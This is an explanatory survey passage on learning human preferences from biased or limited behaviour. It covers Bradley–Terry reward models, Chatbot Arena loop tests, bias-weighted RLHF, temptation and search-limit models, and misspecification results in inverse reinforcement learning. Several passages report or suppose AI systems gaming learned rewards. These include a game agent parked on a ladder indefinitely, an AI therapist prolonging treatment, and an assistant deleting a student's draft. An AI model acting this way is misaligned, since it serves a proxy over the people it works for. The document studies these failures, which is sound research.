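In each pair, the majority picks the better answer. But the log odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, and they would have to add up to 0 for any set of scores to fit all three comparisons exactly. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, and a language model trained with it would favour the second-best answer.

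Dong and colleagues report a result from earlier work that helps explain this. Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method that here ranks answers by their average share of the votes. A wins 60 percent of its votes on average. B wins 40 percent against A and 88 percent against C, which averages 64 percent, so it ranks above A. B's easily seen advantage over C raises its average a great deal.

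In this example, a developer could recover the right ranking by following the majority label on each pair, but that requires several labels per pair and shows only which answer is better. A machine that has to weigh a small risk of serious harm against a likely benefit also needs to know how much better. Xing shows that labels can't determine this even without defaults, because any set of values that puts each pair in the right order fits the data for some choice of β.

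When one option is the default, most people may choose the option they value less. Any values then fit the data, because for any proposed difference Δ we can set the default's effect to η = ℓ − βΔ. This is a narrower version of the general result that behaviour doesn't determine preferences.

Checking whether the log odds cancel doesn't catch every error either. Suppose raters consistently favor long answers, so that each answer's score includes a fixed bonus for its length. The log odds still cancel around every loop, and the reward model fits them perfectly, but the reward it learns combines quality with length.

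### Looking for loops in real votes

Xing tested whether the log odds cancel in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The data covered 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing dropped ties, kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest connected group. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds came from loops that no set of scores could reproduce. Chance alone produces some loops, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The simulated sets averaged 2.5 percent, and fewer than 1 in 100 reached 4.2 percent. The votes therefore probably don't come from a single score per model.

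The departure is small, though, and no individual loop of three models stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. Inattention also isn't the only possible cause. Each pair's votes come from many people asking many different questions, and people who disagree can produce loops however carefully they read. Suppose one voter ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Xing accepts that the test is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't rule out others.

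Xing studied attention itself using data from an older experiment, in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. The estimated β ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of real difference in angle. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already choosing it, so this doesn't show that looking changed their answers.

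An observer could learn a little about the size of the difference from how long a single choice took, but almost nothing from the choice itself. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that companies record how long raters take, to help tell close comparisons from hidden ones.

The bars don't really test this suggestion, because a large difference in angle is always easy to see. A rater who skips the small print may choose between the two contracts as quickly as someone who sees an obvious difference. A fast answer could then make a developer more confident in the least reliable labels.

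### A different β for each label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley–Terry model but give each label its own β. They ask a language model to estimate the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* · (θ − *D*))).

The threshold θ determines how suspect a label can be before it loses influence, and *k* determines how sharply its influence drops. In their main experiment, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so a label with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.998 and one with *D* = 0.6 gets about 0.002. At these settings, the method comes close to deleting the labels that the judge rates as unreliable.

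The Linda problem is an example of a bias in human judgment. People read that Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of such problems. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 on thirty biases, one of which, stereotyping, they left out. They reduced every question to a correct answer and a biased one. They then simulated human raters by creating three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer, trained a reward model on these labels, and used the reward model to train a language model.

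On CogBias, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training and 67.6 percent after training with varying β. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or set at random, it was correct only about 1.7 percent of the time, whereas guessing between two answers would be correct half the time. This low accuracy has the same cause as the machine's error about Tom. Labels that favour the biased answer three to one raise its score above the correct answer's by ln 3, or about 1.1, at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, so it gives the biased answer about 98 percent of the time, although only 75 percent of the labels favour it.

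The results on BRU were similar but less certain. Varying β led to 49.2 percent correct answers, compared with 9 to 10 percent for the fixed values. The 8.3-point improvement over the untrained language model was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

A further test on BRU shows why β has to depend on the answer the rater chose. When the researchers lowered β for questions that tend to provoke bias, regardless of the rater's answer, the language model was right only 9.4 percent of the time. Lowering β equally for all four labels on a question leaves the biased answer ahead by three to one. It also discounts the unusually good evidence from raters who get questions like the Linda problem right.

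The method depends on an accurate judge. The judge for CogBias was a fairly small language model that picked out the more biased of two answers 82.2 percent of the time. For the 21 biases where its accuracy was above 85 percent, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. Before training, Horter and colleagues checked the judge on 20 examples of each bias with known answers and reversed its verdicts where they tended to be wrong. They also chose *k* and θ by how well the results separated correct answers from biased ones. The answer key therefore influenced the method before the final test.

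That reliance on an answer key is the main limit on what the experiment shows about preferences. The experiment uses the benchmark's correct answer as a proxy for what the rater truly prefers. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to get probabilities wrong, but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which BRU also covers. If a rater favours advice to finish a course because the student has already spent two years on it, her reason may be that she values finishing what one starts. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where a long record of experiments shows that people choose less rationally.

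There is no independent record of which of Tom's nights were mistakes. A judge that treats staying up as a lapse would give his late nights a β near zero, and the machine would learn from the early ones that he wants to sleep. If the judge instead treated the early nights as the lapse, perhaps because Tom loves films and worries too much about work, the machine would learn that he wants to stay up.

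## Modelling particular limits of human planning

A machine that treats Tom's late nights as random slips concludes that he prefers videos to sleep, and no positive value of β changes that. But a designer can also give the planner a second parameter for the particular way in which Tom goes wrong. The machine then infers his preferences and his limitation together, using Bayes' rule:

P(*R*, *k* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*, *k*) · P(*R*, *k*),

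where *R* is his reward function and *k* is the size of the limitation. For each pair of *R* and *k*, the machine runs the planner to see how likely such a person would be to do what Tom did. To find out what he wants, it then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs with the same *R*.

### Two unknowns at once

Hyperbolic discounting is a common model of temptation. It divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, so a person with a high *k* cares much less about tomorrow than about tonight. Suppose a night of videos has an immediate value of 6 to Tom. The machine is trying to infer whether feeling rested the next day is worth 4 or 12 to him, and his *k* could be 0 or 2. It starts by giving all four combinations equal probability and assumes that β = 1.

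| Value of rest | *k* | Value of rest as it feels at midnight | Chance that he stays up | Chance that he locks his phone a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 99% | 23% |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 88% | 60% |

After ten nights, nine of them late, the probability that rest is worth 12 to Tom is about 45 percent. More nights in the same proportion would only bring it closer to 50 percent, because the first and last combinations predict the same nights. A machine that assumed *k* = 0 would by now assign a probability close to 100 percent to Tom preferring the videos.

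Suppose an app asks Tom at midnight whether to lock his phone the following night. Both the videos and the rest are a day further away, so with *k* = 2 the videos feel worth 6/3 = 2 and the rest feels worth 12/5 = 2.4. If he accepts, the probability that rest is worth 12 rises to 78 percent, and to 93 percent if he accepts again the next night.

These figures depend on the starting probabilities. If the designer had given *k* = 2 a probability of only 1 percent, the machine would put the chance that Tom prefers sleep at about 1 percent after the ten nights and 5 percent after the first lock. The calculation also treats 12, the value before discounting, as what rest is really worth to Tom. But he may simply care more about tonight than tomorrow, in which case *k* is part of his preferences. The designer can't tell from Tom's behaviour which is right, and so needs a normative assumption of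 the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Treating 12 as the real value seems reasonable here, since Tom regrets his late nights every morning.

### Temptation and false belief

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a fuller version of this model. Its unknowns are what the person wants, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, and what type of planner she is. A naive planner expects her future self to weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated planner knows that she will be tempted. The calculation about the lock assumed that Tom is sophisticated. If he were naive, he would expect to go to bed on time without a lock, so his failure to use one would be weak evidence that he prefers the videos.

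Evans and colleagues illustrated naive and sophisticated planners with a small map of streets containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One diner takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. This looks like a mistake whatever she wanted, because even if she wanted doughnuts, the other branch was nearer. She might be a naive planner who prefers the café from a distance but the doughnuts when they are close. If so, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them as she passes. Another diner takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated planner might.

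False beliefs can explain the same routes. The first diner may not have known that the nearer branch was open. The second may have set out for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing the routes to 120 participants. These participants knew that the diner had accurate information, and they had already seen evidence that she preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who had neither piece of information, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three kinds highest.

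In the last experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose doughnuts twice and take the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, and 27 of the participants (54 percent) thought she did. That is too few to show that most people would agree with the model, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices. A version of the model without temptation concluded that she preferred doughnuts. The participants could also be wrong about the diner, and Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority for later work.

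### People who stop searching

Lee Sedol probably made his losing move because he didn't search far enough, not because he was tempted. A model of that kind of error needs a parameter for how much a person searches. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Each time the person needs a plan, the model draws a random limit on how many situations she will examine. She then heads for the most promising situation she has found, and searches again when her plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

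They tested the model on a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems, in which each key works only once. In one game, the player wants the blue gem and spends her key on the first door in the way, without noticing that she needs more keys to get any further. A perfectly rational player who wanted the blue gem would never do this. But it is a natural mistake for someone who plans only as far as the first door, so it is good evidence that she wants the blue gem.

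In a pilot study, eight people watched ten games and repeatedly judged which gem the player wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the model's and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. In one game the player turned back to fetch a second key, and the Boltzmann model still rated the wrong gem most likely. It treats the noise in each step as independent, so backtracking doesn't look very unusual.

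The model was also much faster. On computer-generated games, it ranked the right gem first 74 percent of the time by three quarters of the way through, while the ordinary Boltzmann model was at chance, 33 percent. The Boltzmann model failed largely for lack of computing time, so this isn't a fair test of the two theories of human error. It has to work out the best policy for every possible goal, and the maze has about 100,000 states. When the researchers gave it the recorded games in advance and had it concentrate on the states that occurred in them, it reached 80 percent. A model that assumes limited search can avoid most of this work, because it only has to search about as far as the player did. It still needs a list of possible goals, and the tests had between three and twenty.

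Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred the search budget itself in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. To show what the Boltzmann formula leaves out, they describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the path is easy to find, and to the blue star when the path to the orange one is just as short but harder to work out. The true values are the same in both cases, so the formula predicts the same choice. In their model, the person runs a search that she could stop at any time and still have an answer. A long search includes all the shorter ones, so the machine can get predictions for every budget from a single run.

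The method's advantage over a Boltzmann model shrank as the tasks became more realistic. In a maze with five simulated agents, it predicted 44 percent of moves, compared with 20 percent for the Boltzmann model, and recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. But these agents followed the search procedure that the method assumed. In a game in which real people described colours to one another, the method identified the intended colour 84.0 percent of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9 percent for the Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7 percent against 83.5.

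In chess, the method predicted about 44.2 percent of human moves, compared with about 43.8 percent for a rival that adjusted a different part of the search. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and slower games, as expected. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that the players wanted to win, so this test shows that a machine can learn people's limits when their goal is given. Only the maze experiment tested the harder task of learning both.

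### Routines inside routines

Searching further doesn't help with an option that never comes to mind. While typing a sentence, Russell doesn't consider stopping to take a rap course. In *Human Compatible* he concludes that a machine has to work out which routine a person is carrying out, what near-term goal it serves, and how that goal relates to what she wants in the long run. The machine would need to learn what kinds of activity make up human lives, in different cultures and for different people. He accepts that nobody can list them all, because people keep inventing new ones, but he thinks even a partial list would be useful.

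*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) turns part of this idea into a human model. In its example, someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi. She doesn't think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be fastest, so an observer shouldn't conclude that she loves sitting in taxis. In the model, a person has a stock of routines as well as single steps, and picks among them with Boltzmann noise. The observer sees only the steps, and so has to add up the probabilities of all the ways routines could have produced them. A trip of 20 steps can be split into consecutive stretches in 524,288 ways, although most of these won't match the person's routines.

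Their main example is a simulated taxi driver on a grid of 25 squares. Each move lowers her reward by 1, except on up to five squares where there is no penalty, perhaps because she enjoys driving there. This allows about 6.7 million reward functions. Suppose she knows the way to her workplace by heart, so she reaches the square next to it by driving to work and then doubling back. A standard method infers from this detour that she likes the road past her workplace. In the experiment, the standard method assigned a lower probability to the true reward function after each further trip, while the method that accounted for her routines continued to assign it a high probability.

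Cundy and Filan then had the machine infer the routines as well. They specified only that the driver had at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 squares, which leaves about 700 possible sets. After five trips, the machine assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55. The standard method assigned that function less than 0.03, even though it had been given the correct β.

They also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia page to another. The program had to use a player's first clicks to distinguish her target from another page that was equally far away. Adding routines for reaching popular pages, such as the one on the United States, raised its accuracy from 62 to 66 percent, but an earlier method with hand-made features still did better.

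About 150 routines fitted the Wikispeedia players best. Cundy and Filan chose them by taking the most popular pages, because inferring them was infeasible. Even 1,000 pages would give about 10^182 possible sets of 150. They therefore thought their method was far from practical. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) later described a way for robots to learn routines from demonstrations that nobody has divided into steps. It aims to imitate experts, though, and a robot can copy an expert's detour without learning whether the expert enjoyed it.

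### Mistaking the means for the end

An observer who thinks the taxi driver likes being near her workplace has mistaken a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small error of this kind can lead to a very bad policy. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

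Their central example has three states. In the first, which we can call waiting, nothing good or bad happens. The second is a means, which costs 1. The third is the end, which brings a large reward, and after it the machine has to go back to waiting. Suppose the end is worth 100, and at each step spent waiting there is a 1 in 100 chance of getting through to the means. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, of which 100 are waiting, and the best policy earns

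(−1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97 per step.

Suppose the machine has learned a reward function that is right except that it gives the means a reward of 2. Under that function, completing the cycle earns (2 + 100) / 102 = 1 per step, while staying at the means forever earns 2 per step. The machine therefore stays at the means, and the person loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result in this example. The same happens with any learned reward for the means above about 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of what the end is worth. If the wait lasted only one step, the learned reward for the means would have to exceed 50 for the machine to stay there.

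This error can arise even if the person makes no mistakes. Developers often learn rewards by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour, and they assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. But a sensible person also cares about where a clip ends. A clip that ends at the means is attractive because the wait is over and the reward of 100 is one step away. Marklund and colleagues describe such a person as comparing

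(reward during the clip) + *V*(last state),

where *V* measures how much reward she can expect from a state onwards, relative to the long-run average. In the example, *V* is about 97 higher at the means than in the waiting state, and about 99 higher at the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and both clips start from the same state, the standard method learns *V* itself, apart from a constant. The machine would then think that the means is almost as good as the end.

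Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and *V*. Even a small share of *V* can keep the machine at the means. With the numbers above, this happens when the mixture is 97 percent reward and 3 percent *V*, which assigns about 1.9 to the means and about 100 to the end.

A real case occurred in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which a program learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward function. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A machine that had learned to value these first short successes might repeat them forever, particularly since a cured patient would stop coming.

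In both cases the machine can rarely reach the end but can return to the means as often as it likes, which makes the error dangerous. Marklund and colleagues' proof that the error leads to the worst possible policy covers only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be less tidy mixtures than their definition requires. A designer could reduce the problem by assuming that people judge clips by the formula above. But *V* depends on what people believe about how to reach their ends, so the machine would have to infer those beliefs too, and even a small remaining error could matter.

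### Anger as a clue

None of these models includes emotion, which Russell thinks largely governs human behaviour. In *Human Compatible* he imagines Harriet, angry and frustrated, slapping a defiant ten-year-old called Alice and regretting it at once. A robot that saw this should usually attribute the slap to anger and a lack of self-control, and should not conclude that Harriet enjoys hurting children. To explain the slap this way, it needs to know what causes anger, how long it lasts and what it makes people do. But emotional actions are not always mistakes. Russell thinks love and gratitude partly constitute what people want, so acting on them can be rational even without much thought.

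Anger can also show what someone cares about. In Russell's example, Alice refuses to do her homework, and Harriet is furious because she wants Alice to do well at school and have a better chance in life than she had. Harriet's slap is a poor guide to her preferences, but her anger is a good one if the robot understands its cause. She might instead be angry because Alice disobeyed her, or because she had a bad day at work. To tell which, the robot could compare her reactions on other occasions. If she stays calm when Alice refuses to tidy her room, disobedience alone is a less likely explanation.

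Temptation and limited search can both be described by formulas that a machine can invert, but Russell offers no such formula for anger. He hopes that rudimentary models of emotion will be enough to prevent the worst errors, but grants that machines can't imagine, as people can, how an experience would feel.

### People who are still learning

Tom's *k* and the diners' tastes stay the same over time. Someone who is still finding out what she likes is harder to model. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), give the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. They ask what a machine can learn from seeing her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

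One version of their model assumes only that the viewer's average regret per film shrinks towards zero. The machine can then find her favourite by guessing each time that she likes best whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret exceeds hers by at most 1. But it can't learn how much she likes anything else. A viewer who always picks thrillers has zero regret whether she dislikes every other kind of film or likes all kinds equally, so when the thrillers run out, the machine has no basis for deciding whether to suggest a comedy.

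The machine can learn more from a viewer who keeps making Boltzmann errors. Suppose her estimates of what she likes approach the truth quickly enough, and she settles into choosing thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. At β = 1, thrillers are worth ln 2 (about 0.7) more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3 (about 1.1) more than documentaries. Her early experiments matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the machine's error in this case, but the bounds become weak if she rarely chooses some of the options.

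They also point out that the Boltzmann model doesn't really describe a limited mind, because a person would have to know the exact value of every option to choose with those probabilities. They leave modelling learners with more realistic limits for future work. A viewer who gives up on documentaries after one dull film fits neither version of their model. She may never discover that she would have loved them, and a machine that learns from her choices will infer that she doesn't like them.

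## What a right or wrong model of the person is worth

A designer who allows for one particular limitation can easily pick the wrong one. Tom may stay up watching videos because they tempt him, because he forgets how tired he will be, or out of habit. To measure how much error a wrong model causes, researchers have to compare the preferences a machine infers with the person's actual preferences. With real people, they would first have to infer those preferences themselves, using a human model that might also be wrong. Most therefore simulate people whose preferences and biases they have chosen.

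### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, created biased people by altering the Bellman equation, which is the dynamic programming rule with a discount factor added:

V_{i+1}(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [ R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ · V_i(*s*′) ], summed over all next states *s*′.

A rational planner applies it again and again until the estimates of future reward, V_i, stop changing, then takes the action with the highest value in each state. People can go wrong in any part of the equation, and Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases, including these three:

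- **Illusion of control.** The person replaces each probability P with Pⁿ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a move really succeeds 80 percent of the time, someone with *n* = 2 believes that it succeeds 94 percent of the time.
- **Short-sightedness.** The person applies the equation only *h* times, so she ignores any reward more than *h* steps away.
- **Attention to extremes.** The person replaces the sum of present and future reward with the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV. At α = 1, she maximises the expected value of her best moment.

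The last of these is a bias only if the person wants the largest sum. Harriet cares only about the best moment of her life, so the same choice would be correct for her.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The machine watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, −ln P(true reward function | behaviour), so lower was better.

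When the machine treated a biased person as only noisy, with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had not watched her at all. A machine that gives all 64 reward functions equal probability has a log loss of ln 64, about 4.2. If it becomes so sure of a wrong one that it gives the true one a probability of only 1 in 1,000, its log loss rises to 6.9. The machine can be misled when, for example, a short-sighted person on a small grid walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a bigger one further off. If it assumes she saw both, it infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

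In many cases the machine did much better than with the noise model when its model of the person had the right bias, even if the strength of the bias was wrong. It also did better than with the noise model when there were two kinds of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor, and its model had one in place of the other.

### What a short-sighted driver reveals

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that a perfectly rational person is not always the easiest to learn from. Seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which a person's behaviour revealed more than a rational person's, provided the machine knew the bias and saw enough steps. The exception was a bias that distorts gains and losses. The researchers compared each bias at its best strength, so the result shows that biases can be informative, not that they usually are.

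They explain the result with a simulated driver who wants to merge between two slower cars. The machine is trying to learn which of four levels of importance she gives to keeping up her speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in all four cases, so the machine learns almost nothing from watching her. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to her, but if it matters a lot, she tries to overtake the front car and goes off the road.

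After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the machine gave the true answer a probability of about 25 percent on average, the same as guessing. The average was 44 percent for the five-step driver and 50 percent for the three-step driver. We would expect these figures if the five-step driver behaved differently for one of the four possibilities and the three-step driver for two.

Noise can help for the same reason. Suppose one option is worth θ, which is positive, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first option, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann chooser takes it more often the more it is worth, so an observer can work out θ from how often she slips. Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

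I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π),

where H is uncertainty measured as entropy. In this example, it is zero for the rational person and as large as it can be for the Boltzmann chooser.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot's model of the person accounted for the short-sightedness, and demonstrating short-sighted driving on a real road would be dangerous.

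The simulations don't show how much of this benefit would remain with real people. Each simulated person had a single bias of constant strength, whereas Tom may have several that change with his mood. In the driving experiments, the machine was also given exactly how far ahead the driver planned, and one of the two inference methods started its search from the true answer. The results therefore show what a machine could gain from a correct model without showing how it could get one.

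### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a student to show how a wrong model can mislead. The student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late, probably because she underestimated the work. A designer who attributed the lateness to a weakness for immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant built on that model might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

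Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by having a neural network learn the person's planner from her behaviour. Because every reward function is compatible with every policy, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out someone who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is consistently bad at getting it, so they added one of two further assumptions:

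- The machine knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the network to reproduce her behaviour there, then looks for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour elsewhere.
- The person is close to optimal. The machine first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

The study tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people, some biased, some noisy and some both, who moved around 14-by-14 grids. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards was also given the person's rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the share of the maximum possible true reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the learned rewards.

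| What the machine did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann chooser | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows that the impossibility theorem matters in practice. Without an assumption about how well people choose, the learned rewards were almost worthless.

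Learning the planner scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming a Boltzmann chooser, but it used a neural network, which only approximates a planner. For an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent and a network about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

Their results support that conclusion only for people who choose without noise. For those people, including the biased ones, the exact planner did better than both learned planners. For an unbiased but noisy person, the exact planner scored under 9 percent, while the learned planners scored about 91 percent. An exact planner that expected more noise might have done better still.

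The assumption that people plan the same way everywhere may be less likely to hold outside a grid. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. The supermarket customers also give reason to doubt it, since their consistency in an experiment didn't carry over to their shopping.

### When a nearly correct model is enough

No human model will ever be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the learned preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the model's error in a state by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

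D(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σ π\*(*a*) · ln[ π\*(*a*) / π̃(*a*) ], summed over all actions *a*,

where π\* is how the person really chooses and π̃ is how the model expects her to choose. It is zero if the two agree. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers, θ\* for the true one and θ̃ for the one the machine learns.

They first prove a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. Take any human model, any set of observed actions, and any limit ε on the model's error, however small. There is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state, and for whom each observed action was the most likely one, but

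‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ · max ‖θ − θ′‖², over all possible θ and θ′.

The squared error is therefore more than half as large as it could possibly be.

The proof relies on a person who behaves very unusually. Suppose a driver in the data turns the wheel by 31.07 degrees. The proof can assume a narrow spike in probability at exactly that angle, so that she is much less likely to turn it by 31.08. The spike hardly changes her overall behaviour, but it completely changes which preferences best explain the data. Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that such people exist.

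They also prove an encouraging result. Suppose that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward numbers, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*, for both the person and the model. Then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/*c*) · E[ D(π\* ‖ π̃) ],

where the average on the left is over possible data sets and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards. The condition rules out, for example, someone who starts to prefer vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding to her. Hong and colleagues accept that some simple navigation problems violate it.

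The limit can be very loose. For a Boltzmann chooser with two options and β = 1, where the only unknown is how much better one option is, the factor 2/*c* is about 10 if the difference is at most 1. It rises to about 300 if the difference can be as large as 5, because someone who almost always takes the better option reveals little about how much better it is.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They then had a machine infer where the players were trying to land, using human models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The machine's error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

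This test is fairly easy because the machine had to learn only one number. The models also improved by moving directly from the assumption of a perfect pilot towards the truth, and progress in psychology may be less direct.

### Why another pair of theorems is more pessimistic

Two lists of numbers can be close together and still represent opposite preferences. If the back road is worth 0.01 more than the motorway to one commuter and 0.01 less to another, the numbers differ by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether the learned reward function ranks policies correctly. Let *f* be the machine's human model and *g* the way the person really chooses. The machine learns a reward function *R*_h that satisfies

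*f*(*R*_h) = *g*(*R*\*),

where *R*\* is the true one. They call *f* robust to *g* if *R*_h is then certain to agree with *R*\* about which policies are optimal or, on a stricter standard, about the ranking of all policies. Their main results are:

- A model that assumes optimal choices is not robust to any error.
- A Boltzmann model identifies the right optimal policies if the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best one most often in every state. Otherwise it can't guarantee this.
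- A Boltzmann model gets the whole ranking right only if the person really is a Boltzmann chooser, although the machine may have the wrong β.
- None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong account of where actions lead.

The second result gives a condition under which it is safe to treat mistakes as noise. The commuter who takes the worse road 27 percent of the time meets it, and Tom, who stays up nine nights in ten, doesn't.

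Skalse and Abate presumed that if the discount factor was nearly right, the learned preferences would be nearly right too. Their sequel showed that there is no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance *d* between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if the machine assumes one discount factor and the person has another, no standard model can guarantee

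*d*(*R*_h, *R*\*) ≤ ε for any ε < 0.5,

however close the two discount factors are. The only condition is that the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. At a distance of 0.5 or more, the learned reward function may say almost nothing about the true one.

Suppose a reward function gives a commuter 950 for arriving at a café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reward and penalty cancel out, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. A machine that assumes 0.95 can't tell from her behaviour whether they are part of her preferences. But if her real discount factor is 0.9, together they are worth 950 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 50. A machine that learned this reward and penalty and then planned with 0.9 would keep sending her to the café. A larger reward and penalty would produce the same error even if the two discount factors were much closer.

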